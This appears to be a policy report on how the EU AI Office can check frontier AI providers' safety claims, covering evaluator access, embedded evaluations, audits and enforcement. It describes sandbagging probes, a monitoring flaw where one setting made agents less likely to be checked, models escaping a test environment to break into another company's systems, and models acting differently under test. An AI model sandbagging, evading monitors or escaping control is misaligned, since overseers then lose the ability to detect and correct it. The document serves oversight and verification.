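If the model could have solved those 20 tasks, its real score is about 68. One weakness is that the probe learned from failures the model was told to produce, and a model that decides for itself to fail might have different internal activity. In research on models with openly available parameters, this kind of access has been the most useful for uncovering possible sandbagging. However, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted it on a closed commercial model by January 2026. A provider that relied on a clean probe result would be placing a lot of trust in a method with little record on models like its own.

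### Protecting the model and the company's secrets

Deeper access also reveals more about how the company built its model. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and may be able to reconstruct some of the parameters with access to activations and gradients. A dishonest evaluator, or a thief who stole an evaluator's login, could use a helpful-only version for a real cyberattack. Someone who works for several providers might also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

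The provider can avoid much of this risk by running the evaluator's experiments on its servers and returning only the results. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their task requires, and record every action. For the most sensitive documents, it can set up a reading room on its premises.

Cryptography may also help eventually. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the data behind it. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip, let evaluators run a program on a model they can't copy. For now, these tools are inefficient for very large computations, and enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

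A provider can sometimes offer one kind of access in place of another. If it won't reveal its training data, it can allow deeper access to the model. If the schedule is tight, it can share word probabilities, which reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. These substitutions have limits, because a team with one week will hardly benefit from a thousand pages of internal test reports, and even complete documentation may not reveal a backdoor that shows up only in the model's activations.

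Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" and unlikely to create significant security risks. That is slightly optimistic given what they write about word probabilities, but a provider can limit how many it returns. Security is a better reason to refuse an outside firm AL3 access over the internet than to refuse it the same access in a supervised room.

### What evaluators have been given

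In April 2025, METR reported that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model for a relatively short time and only with simple agent software, and that more effort would probably have improved the model's performance. METR made clear that the published score was therefore a lower limit on what o3 could do.

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers relies largely on the companies' own survey answers. The table shows the five developers for which the institute found some outside testing. The time listed for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues and applies to two evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

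| Developer and model | Longest access before release | Deepest access reported | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | An early version of the model | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Company approval for tests before release; none needed for tests of the released model |
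| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Safety filters off | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok-4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | No approval needed after release |

The comparison found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it covered.

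None of the five developers reported access to a model's internal workings, so all reported access was at or below AL1. OpenAI's longest period was shorter than 20 business days, and Google's may have been. Anthropic's figure is the most striking because the AI Security Institute received its version of the model on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the duties under the AI Act began. The Code's 20 days apply to most but not all evaluations, so this doesn't prove a breach, but Anthropic would have needed a good explanation for such a large difference.

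xAI reported the longest access but didn't name its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them what they found. Google's evaluators chose their own methods, but Google staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. OpenAI agreed on excerpts with its evaluators for the document it publishes with each model, but kept the final say over what the document included.

Some of the most informative outside work of 2026 took place on the developers' premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, describes two cases. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single setting made the system misclassify what the agents were doing, so that it was much less likely to check them. Testing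 the model alone could not have revealed this flaw, because it was in Anthropic's own software.

In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could study records of what the models had done, but couldn't test whether the same model would do it again. Both visits were shorter than 20 business days.

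### The case for working inside the company

These visits were early examples of embedded evaluation, in which evaluators get employee-like access. In a call for workshop participants on 27 November 2026, the European Commission said this access covers a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The Code doesn't require embedded evaluation. But the AI Office wants the workshop to establish the state of the art in such evaluations, and signatories whose evaluations fall short of it may later have to explain why.

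Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late and covers too little. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as the OpenAI incident showed. The danger also depends on the company's controls, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

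Embedded evaluators could instead check what the developer claims about the whole process. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around attempts to confirm or refute a developer's safety claims. For the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four of them:

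- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- the model never attempted it while the company was using it;
- monitors would notice it in the model's reasoning.

An ordinary outside evaluator can work on the second claim and partly on the fourth. Checking the first requires examining the training data, the reward signals and intermediate versions of the model, and checking the third requires records of how staff and software used the model inside the company. Embedding evaluators is therefore most valuable for loss of control and other risks that depend on a company's conduct, and adds less for questions such as how well a model answers virologists' questions.

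In the GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues add that although deeper access usually increases the risk of leaks, an evaluator who works on the company's devices in a locked room can see more than a remote one while taking less information away. Similarly, when the European Central Bank inspects a bank, that bank provides secure offices and lets the inspectors read its systems but not change them. Embedded evaluators would also already know the company's systems when something went wrong, and could investigate without first negotiating a contract.

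Developers have reasons to hesitate about embedding evaluators, who may overhear secrets unrelated to their task or hear concerns that employees haven't raised with management. A court may also demand the evaluators' notes. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedding is voluntary, careful companies take on a legal risk that careless ones avoid.

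### Minimum conditions and the first pilots

Besides the financial conditions in its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum set conditions for how embedded evaluators should work. Companies should host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, be able to talk to staff one to one, and have direct contact with the board. They should also have protection from retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Companies may remove sensitive material from a publication, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

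The GovAI paper goes further on frequency, recommending continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least every three months. Under its proposals, a company that refuses a request for information should tell the evaluators why. Serious concerns should go to the board and, if that fails, to a government body.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-like access in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months on questions close to the four claims above. That is far more staff and time than any outside evaluator in the 2025 comparison was reported to have. METR is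 to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and review selected safety tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, controls its own report, and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

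Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction weakens the case for embedding the most, because other evaluators can't reach those models. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will read them. But the findings may never reach the AI Office, because providers submit Model Reports only for models they place on the market.

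The rules on talking to staff are also restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal chat. She considers employee interviews important because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

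Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI against rumours, but a worried employee's account may stay private if no document supports it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's commitment.

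### What the AI Office wants to know

The AI Office plans an online workshop in January 2027, and its questions cover many of the areas where the OpenAI pilots fell short. The European Commission asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, usage logs and incident records, how long they should stay, and who settles disputes over widening the assessment. It also asks on what grounds and for how long a provider may remove material from the report or delay its publication, and whether the report should show where something is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions.

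The Office's questions about qualifications are newer. It asks how to take an embedded evaluator's record into account when much of their best work may be confidential. It also raises the possibility of public grades for embedded evaluators, which it might award itself.

The Office will select participants based on written proposals and particularly welcomes people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to soon. Few people have done such evaluations, and most of them worked on terms a developer had agreed to. If the Office treated those terms as the state of the art, it would make developers' current preferences the standard. The stricter conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which the Office cites as an example, would be a better starting point.

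### When evaluators grow close to their hosts

An evaluator who spends months sharing an office with the people they assess may come to see the risks as those people do. The evaluator will understand why a team skipped a test before a deadline, and may find the omission easier to excuse. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, so declarations of financial interest won't prevent it.

Before the pilots, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience is a good reason to choose Apollo, but its staff may now have to judge whether methods they helped to test are good enough. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval before they can start, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts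 of interest. Even a fair screening process gives a company some influence over who examines it.

Using several evaluators helps only if they differ. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the same people sit on the boards of several members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and that many of these organisations grew with funding from the effective altruism movement, whose donors are particularly interested in catastrophic risks from AI. Shared funding is more likely to make evaluators overlook the same risks than to bias their findings towards a developer. It isn't evidence of such bias, and these donors might even prefer alarming results. But four teams that all look for models plotting against their developers, for example, could all overlook discrimination.

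The AI Office's list includes two remedies from other industries. The first is a cooling-off period. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. The second is to rotate the individual evaluators, though the team loses knowledge when people leave. In a team of six where each newcomer needs two months to learn the company's systems, replacing everyone every four months would mean that members spend half their time learning. Replacing only two people every four months would let each person stay for a year and spend a sixth of it learning, and the team would always have four people who know the systems. Newcomers can also question things the others no longer notice.

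## Checking what a provider says it has done

Outside evaluators see only part of a provider's work, and the AI Office learns about most of the rest from the provider's own documents. To decide how far it can rely on those documents, the Office has to determine separately whether the provider followed the procedure it describes, whether the results it reports are true, and whether those results support its conclusion that the risk is acceptable.

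A provider can do well on any two of these and fail on the third. In the invented example, the model solved 48 of 100 attack tasks, the risk tier begins at 60, and the safety margin is ten points. The provider may have run the test as promised, but with software that crashed on several tasks, so the score of 48 is too low. Or the score may be correct, but the provider's own records show that the margin should be 15 points. Or the score and the margin may both be sound, but the outside evaluators never got the access the report describes.

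### The evidence the Code makes available

Evidence about procedure comes mainly from the provider's files. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, and to give them to the AI Office on request. The signatory must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing one method over another. But the Code doesn't clearly apply the ten-year period to these records, and the signatory may wait to compile them until the Office asks. An account written for a regulator two years later is much weaker evidence than a note from the week of the decision, so the Office should ask for the original minutes and messages.

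The Office can also compare the provider's account with that of its outside evaluators, who may describe their access and resources to the Office directly. If a provider claims that it gave an evaluator 20 business days and the evaluator reports nine, the Office can start by asking about that discrepancy.

This direct channel covers the evaluators' working conditions but not necessarily their findings. The provider includes the evaluators' reports in the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract could keep an unfavourable report out. Evaluators can prevent this by insisting on a clause that lets them send their full report to the Office.

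The Office can check the reported results against transcripts of the tests, which record what the model received and produced. The provider must supply at least five random samples per evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. It can also show that its tests are reproducible by securely giving the Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques, or by having an independent party repeat the tests.

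The Code gives the Office less help in judging whether the results support the provider's conclusion. The provider has to justify that conclusion in the Model Report, but the report may omit choices behind the justification. Martino Lena observes that nothing compels providers to disclose, as decisions, what they count as a conclusive evaluation and when they stop testing. The duty to keep track of key decisions partly addresses this, but only if the Office knows what to ask for.

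The decision to stop testing can change the outcome even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, and a provider needs a score below 55% on 100 tasks. By chance, a single run gives such a score about 13% of the time. If the provider can run the test five times with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, its chance of getting the score it needs rises to about 50%:

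1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50

If a provider ran an evaluation five times and reported only one run, the transcripts from that run would all be genuine. Leaving out the other four would breach the Code of Practice, which requires the provider to report all results relevant to understanding the risk, but the AI Office could discover the omission only from a log of every run.

### How many transcripts are enough?

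Five samples reveal a common fault but usually miss a rare one. Suppose 5% of the transcripts from a large evaluation are flawed, perhaps because a tool crashed and the scoring software recorded the crash as a failure by the model. The chance that five random samples include at least one flawed transcript is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

A reviewer who reads only five will therefore miss the problem about three times out of four. With 59 samples the chance of finding at least one rises to 95%:

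1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

The number needed depends on how common the flaw is.

| Share of flawed transcripts | Chance that five samples show one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

This is why the AI Office's right to ask for more is valuable. The provider must then supply a "sufficiently large number" of random samples from the evaluation in question. The Code doesn't say how many, but the Office can work it out from the rarest flaw that would affect the conclusion. In the invented attack test, correcting five successes wrongly recorded as failures could raise the score from 48 to 53, and with a margin of ten, the model would then be in the tier. A flaw in 5% of transcripts is therefore worth finding, and 59 samples is a reasonable request for a test with many transcripts.

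A flaw is much easier to miss if it is confined to one important test than if it affects every test. A Model Report with 20 evaluations contains at least 100 samples, so if 5% of the outputs in every evaluation were flawed, at least one flawed output would appear in the samples more than 99% of the time.

These figures assume that the samples are random and that the reviewer recognises every flaw. If the reviewer notices only half of the flawed transcripts, the chance of finding at least one in 59 samples falls from 95% to 78%. The provider draws the samples itself. The Office could make cheating harder by asking for a numbered list of all transcripts and choosing the numbers, although the provider could still leave transcripts off the list.

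### Running the tests again

Repeating a test is the most direct check on a reported score. It requires computing time, engineers and access to the same version of the model, so a verifier would normally repeat only the tests that the release decision depends on.

Two teams can report their results honestly and still get different scores by chance. If the first team measures 48% on 100 tasks and the second uses 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, their scores could easily differ by up to 14 points. A second score of 58% wouldn't show that the provider lied, but it would show that a margin of ten points was too small. With 1,000 tasks each, the expected difference falls to within about four points. A repeated test also has the same weaknesses as the original.

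Anyone with access to a released model can rerun public benchmarks without the provider's cooperation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an index, built by the organisation EuroSafeAI, that compares 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the Code's four specified risks. Because a model's training data may have included the public questions, the final score counts only answers to altered versions of them. Four of these versions change such things as the wording or framing, and another places the request in a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish the task.

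Under the index's worst-case setting, which counts only the lowest score on each item, the 18 models score 14 to 37 points lower than they do on average. Part of this drop can be due to chance. If a model gave a safe answer 90% of the time, independently in each of an item's five versions, its average would be 90, but it would be safe in all five versions of only 59% of the items (0.9^5). The drop therefore doesn't prove that a model is particularly weak against certain wordings, but the worst case still matters because an attacker can rephrase a request until one version works.

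Some of the altered items may also have become different questions. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of alterations preserved the original harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation. The automated grading looks more reliable, because the two AI models that grade the answers agree with human graders about as well as the humans agree with each other.

The index also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100:

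score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight w, and a higher result means less risk. In an invented example, a capable model has a safety score of s = 80 and a capability score of c = 60, while a weaker model has s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0 only safety counts, and the capable model leads 80 to 60. At w = 0.5 the capable model scores about 57 and the weaker one about 69. The ranking reverses although neither model has changed, so a provider that quotes its rank in a Model Report should also state the value of w.

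A rerun like this can challenge a provider's claim that its released model refuses harmful requests. It can't confirm how capable the model would be without its safeguards, which is what many risk tiers measure. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. Readers may miss this. In a survey of 21 users, 20 reported understanding what the score meant, but only 10 understood what it did not represent.

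### Audits with graded assurance

An audit goes further than a model evaluation because the auditor also checks the company's claims about its own conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out the most detailed proposal for such audits. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by a former policy chief of OpenAI, led the work and published it when the institute launched. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

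| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
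| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's claims on trust, so they can say little about whether it followed its own procedure. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff to check whether practice matches policy. This is the first level at which auditors address all three of the verifier's questions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might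 be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The main reason to audit the whole company is that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may carry them out in small steps once a product gives it tools. A company may guard its public service well but leave the computers that store the model's parameters exposed, so a thief could run the model without the service's safeguards. An evaluator who looks only at the model would find neither problem.

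Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, such as when the company gives the model new tools. They think an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. The AI Office could apply the same principle when it reads a Model Report, so that a provider doesn't do better by withholding a damaging log than by handing it over.

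Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they would benefit from more demand for audits. The proposal also describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, the costs look modest for companies of this size, since auditing ten providers at AAL-2 would cost from about $10 million.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. The Code's wording gives this reading limited support, because it calls for outside auditors only where they are available and appropriate.

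### Computing power and the identity of the model

Some false claims cannot be detected by reading a Model Report because they concern things left out of it, such as a second model that the company trained and uses only internally. One way to look for them is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the computing power a company could have used and compares the total with the uses the company reports.

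Suppose a provider has 20,000 H100 chips and accounts for 36 million chip-hours over 90 days. The chips could have run for 43.2 million chip-hours, which leaves 7.2 million unexplained. At the rate in the Commission's example, about 5.6 million chip-hours are enough to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The provider could therefore have used the unexplained hours to train a model that it should have notified to the Commission. Repairs and idle time could also explain the gap, so the next step would be to ask for maintenance records.

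Compute accounting doesn't show whether a model is safe, and it misses chips that the company rented elsewhere and didn't declare. It is also technically hard. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to accept claims about computing power without verifying them, and even complete logs help only if the company can't edit them. Stronger versions would use cryptography to reveal later changes to the logs.

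The model a provider tested may also differ from the one it sells. A provider may test a version in September, retrain it in October and release it in November with a report that describes the September version. At AAL-2, auditors would compare the two versions' statistical signatures by sending both the same requests many times and checking whether the answers follow the same pattern. This method is fairly cheap and needs no access to the parameters, but it could miss a small change that affects only rare requests. It could also show a mismatch when the underlying model is the same but the filters or standing instructions differ.

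Hardware attestation would give firmer proof. A chip signs a statement about the software and model it is running, and a verifier can compare that statement with a fingerprint of the tested version. This belongs to AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, have taken an early step by testing protected evaluations on secure chips, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. Even perfect attestation would establish only which model someone tested, not whether the test was good.

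### Whistleblowers

An employee may know things that no log contains, for example that a manager told the team to stop a test when the score began to rise. Whistleblowers are most useful for checking procedure, where outsiders have the least evidence, and they require very few resources from the authorities.

The Code lists protection from retaliation and a yearly notice to workers about the company's whistleblower policy only as examples of a healthy risk culture, so a signatory that lacked one of them would not automatically be in breach. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive gives firmer protection. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements, and the Code leaves it intact. An engineer in California who reports to EU authorities may still struggle to rely on European law against an American employer.

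Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who disclose unaccounted-for computing power or the theft of a model. A bounty could offset some of the career risk, but it could also attract weak claims that take time to examine. A whistleblower may be mistaken or know only part of what happened, so a report is usually most useful for deciding which records to request or which test to repeat. A lack of reports proves very little, since employees may be afraid to speak or may not know that anything is wrong.

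### How events after release test the assessment

A Model Report makes predictions about how people will use a model and how well the safeguards will hold. After release, the provider can compare them with what happens. The Code requires appropriate post-market monitoring and suggests methods that include:

- collecting feedback from users and offering anonymous reporting channels;
- paying people who find flaws;
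- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for signs of misuse;
- analysing records of the model's use in ways that protect privacy;
- following up breaches of the terms of use.

If the provider runs products built on the model, it must also monitor the model in those products. The provider will know much less about a model that anyone can download, because people can run it on their own computers without leaving any record with the provider.

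Monitoring is a good test of claims about frequent events. Suppose a provider reports that its safeguards stop nine out of ten determined groups, then identifies 30 such groups and finds that nine got through. If the claim were true, a result this bad or worse would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The real failure rate may be higher than 30%, since groups that get through are the most likely to remain unnoticed.

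One year without a rare disaster is weak evidence of how likely that disaster is. In the invented hospital scenario, the provider estimated a 6% chance of a successful attack each year. If the true figure were 12%, the chance of a year without one would still be 88%, compared with 94% if the estimate were right. A provider therefore cannot prove its estimate by citing one year without incidents.

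If a serious incident occurs, the provider has to report it to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, by a deadline that depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
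| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. A provider must report an incident if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, even indirectly. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the provider's response. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report analyses the root causes and any safeguard that failed. The provider must keep its records on the incident for at least five years.

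The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from when the harm happens. Suppose attackers permanently disable a hospital network on 1 March and the provider learns on 10 March that they used its model. The report is due on 12 March, 11 days after the attack. This gives providers some reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to tell customers and others how to report incidents.

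The final report gives the Office its best chance to check the original assessment. The Office can see whether the provider had foreseen such an attack, which safeguard was supposed to stop it, and how reliable the provider had said that safeguard was. One incident doesn't prove that a low risk estimate was wrong, but if the attack followed a path that appears in none of the provider's scenarios, the provider should explain why it missed that path. The Office could learn the same things from near misses, where no harm occurred, but the Code requires providers to report them only as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

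### How much rests on the provider's word?

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter on AI safety to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's national governments. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, particularly those about computing power and test results, and to use its powers in full. They also want the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

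Providers largely assess themselves. They write the Model Report, keep the records, draw the samples and judge when a risk is acceptable. The main exception is outside evaluation of the model. The AI Office also has limited capacity. Just before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That may be enough to read every Model Report closely, but probably not to repeat the main tests for each model and trace each company's computing power as well.

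Those who think the present system is adequate can argue that a declaration to a regulator differs from a press release. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the Act is strong enough because fines or even bans back up its duties. The Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. If the Office doubts a statement in a Model Report, it can ask about it in a formal request, and a false answer is then an offence in itself.

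How well this deters lying depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could gain €100 million by overstating its test results and releasing a model early. The maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If the company considered only the money, the expected fine would exceed the gain only if the chance of receiving the full fine were above one in six. Possible damage to its reputation or a ban would lower that threshold. But if the Office could hardly ever detect a false result, even a large fine would deter few companies. Liability therefore works best alongside the verification the letter asks for and can't replace it.

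The AI Office can also check a provider's claims through confidential dialogue. A provider may admit a doubt or a failed test to the Office if it trusts that the admission won't become public. The Code supports such openness by protecting business secrets and stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Dialogue is probably the quickest way to clear up an ambiguous result, and it costs far less than an audit. But it depends on what the provider chooses to raise, and outsiders can't tell whether the Office asked hard questions.

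Liability and dialogue don't deal well with honest mistakes. A provider that believes its faulty score isn't lying, and it can't report an error it hasn't noticed. A margin that is too small isn't a false statement either. The case for independent verification holds even if every provider tells the truth, so it is stronger than the letter's emphasis on self-declarations suggests. With limited staff, the Office should first check the few results on which a release decision depends, and choose some further checks at random so that providers can't predict them.

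### A checklist for judging a Model Report

The following questions need no special access, and a vague answer to any of them is a reason to ask for more:

- Does the report identify the exact version tested and everything that changed before release?
- Did the provider follow its Framework, and does it explain each departure?
- Does the report cover every run of the important tests, and did the provider decide in advance when to stop?
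- Who drew the sample transcripts, and are there enough of them to reveal a flaw that would change the result?
- Do the outside evaluators describe their access, time and findings in the same way as the provider does?
- Could another team repeat the decisive test with the material supplied?
- Would the risk still be acceptable if the least certain assumption were wrong by a factor of two?
- Since the provider wrote the report, has any condition arisen that it said would undermine its conclusion?

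## How the Commission evaluates models and enforces the duties

If a provider's answers about its Model Report stay vague, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, test the model, tell the provider to withdraw it from the EU market and impose a fine. The AI Act calls several of these orders "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with them.

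| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Discuss its practices informally |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance | Supply correct and complete documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Give access to the model |
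| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Pay, or challenge the fine in court |

The Commission can sometimes skip steps. It can fine a provider for a false answer without testing the model, and it can test a model to investigate a systemic risk without first requesting documents.

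### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office regards technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It planned to continue them after August 2026, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers if dialogue wasn't enough. A dialogue can clear up misunderstandings quickly, but the fines for incomplete or misleading answers clearly apply only to formal requests.

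Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep under the Act and any additional information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline (European Commission, *Article 91*).

In the invented example, a provider reports that its model solved 48 of 100 attack tasks. Adding a margin of ten points brings the score to 58, just below the risk tier at 60. Suppose the AI Office asks for a log of every run, and the provider sends only one log although its staff ran the test five times. This may be a second breach, and it is easier to prove than a badly chosen margin. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to decide in advance who answers such requests and who checks the answers for accuracy.

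The Office can also ask about risks outside the four the Code specifies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, so a provider that dismissed discrimination in one sentence should expect a question about it.

### Testing the model

Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it received under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board. It may also start a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access to the model.

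Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, in force since 10 August 2026, also lets the European Commission request access to the model's weights (its parameters) and to the computers that host it. It also allows evaluators to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. Access can include everything the provider's own employees can use. This is more access than OpenAI has granted Transluce in its pilot.

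The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If the Office only wants to know whether a released chatbot refuses dangerous requests, it would struggle to justify demanding the weights. It has a much stronger case if it suspects that the model is underperforming on purpose, because the most informative methods examine the model's internal activity.

The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and may set a minimum speed. Speed can determine whether a test is possible. If evaluators want to run an agent task 1,000 times and each run needs 200 calls to the model, the 200,000 calls take almost two weeks at ten calls a minute, but about 33 hours at 100 a minute. Without a minimum speed, a provider could grant access and still make a serious evaluation impractical, which the regulation forbids.

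The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. Otherwise the provider could work out from the logs what the Office suspects. But logs also help to detect when someone is using an evaluator's stolen account, and they can be used to settle disputes about what happened in a test. The Office should therefore keep its own complete record whenever it requires the provider to switch off logging.

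In the invented case, the Office might run the 100 attack tasks on a version of the model without safeguards and with better tools, and find that the model solves 62 of them. The provider could object that the Office used an unusually strong setup. The Office would then have to show that the attackers in the provider's own risk scenario could build a similar one.

### Who carries out the evaluation

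The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers and protect confidential information. The regulation lets the Commission publish an open call with selection criteria and use the responses to build a standing list, from which it can later appoint experts without another selection. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

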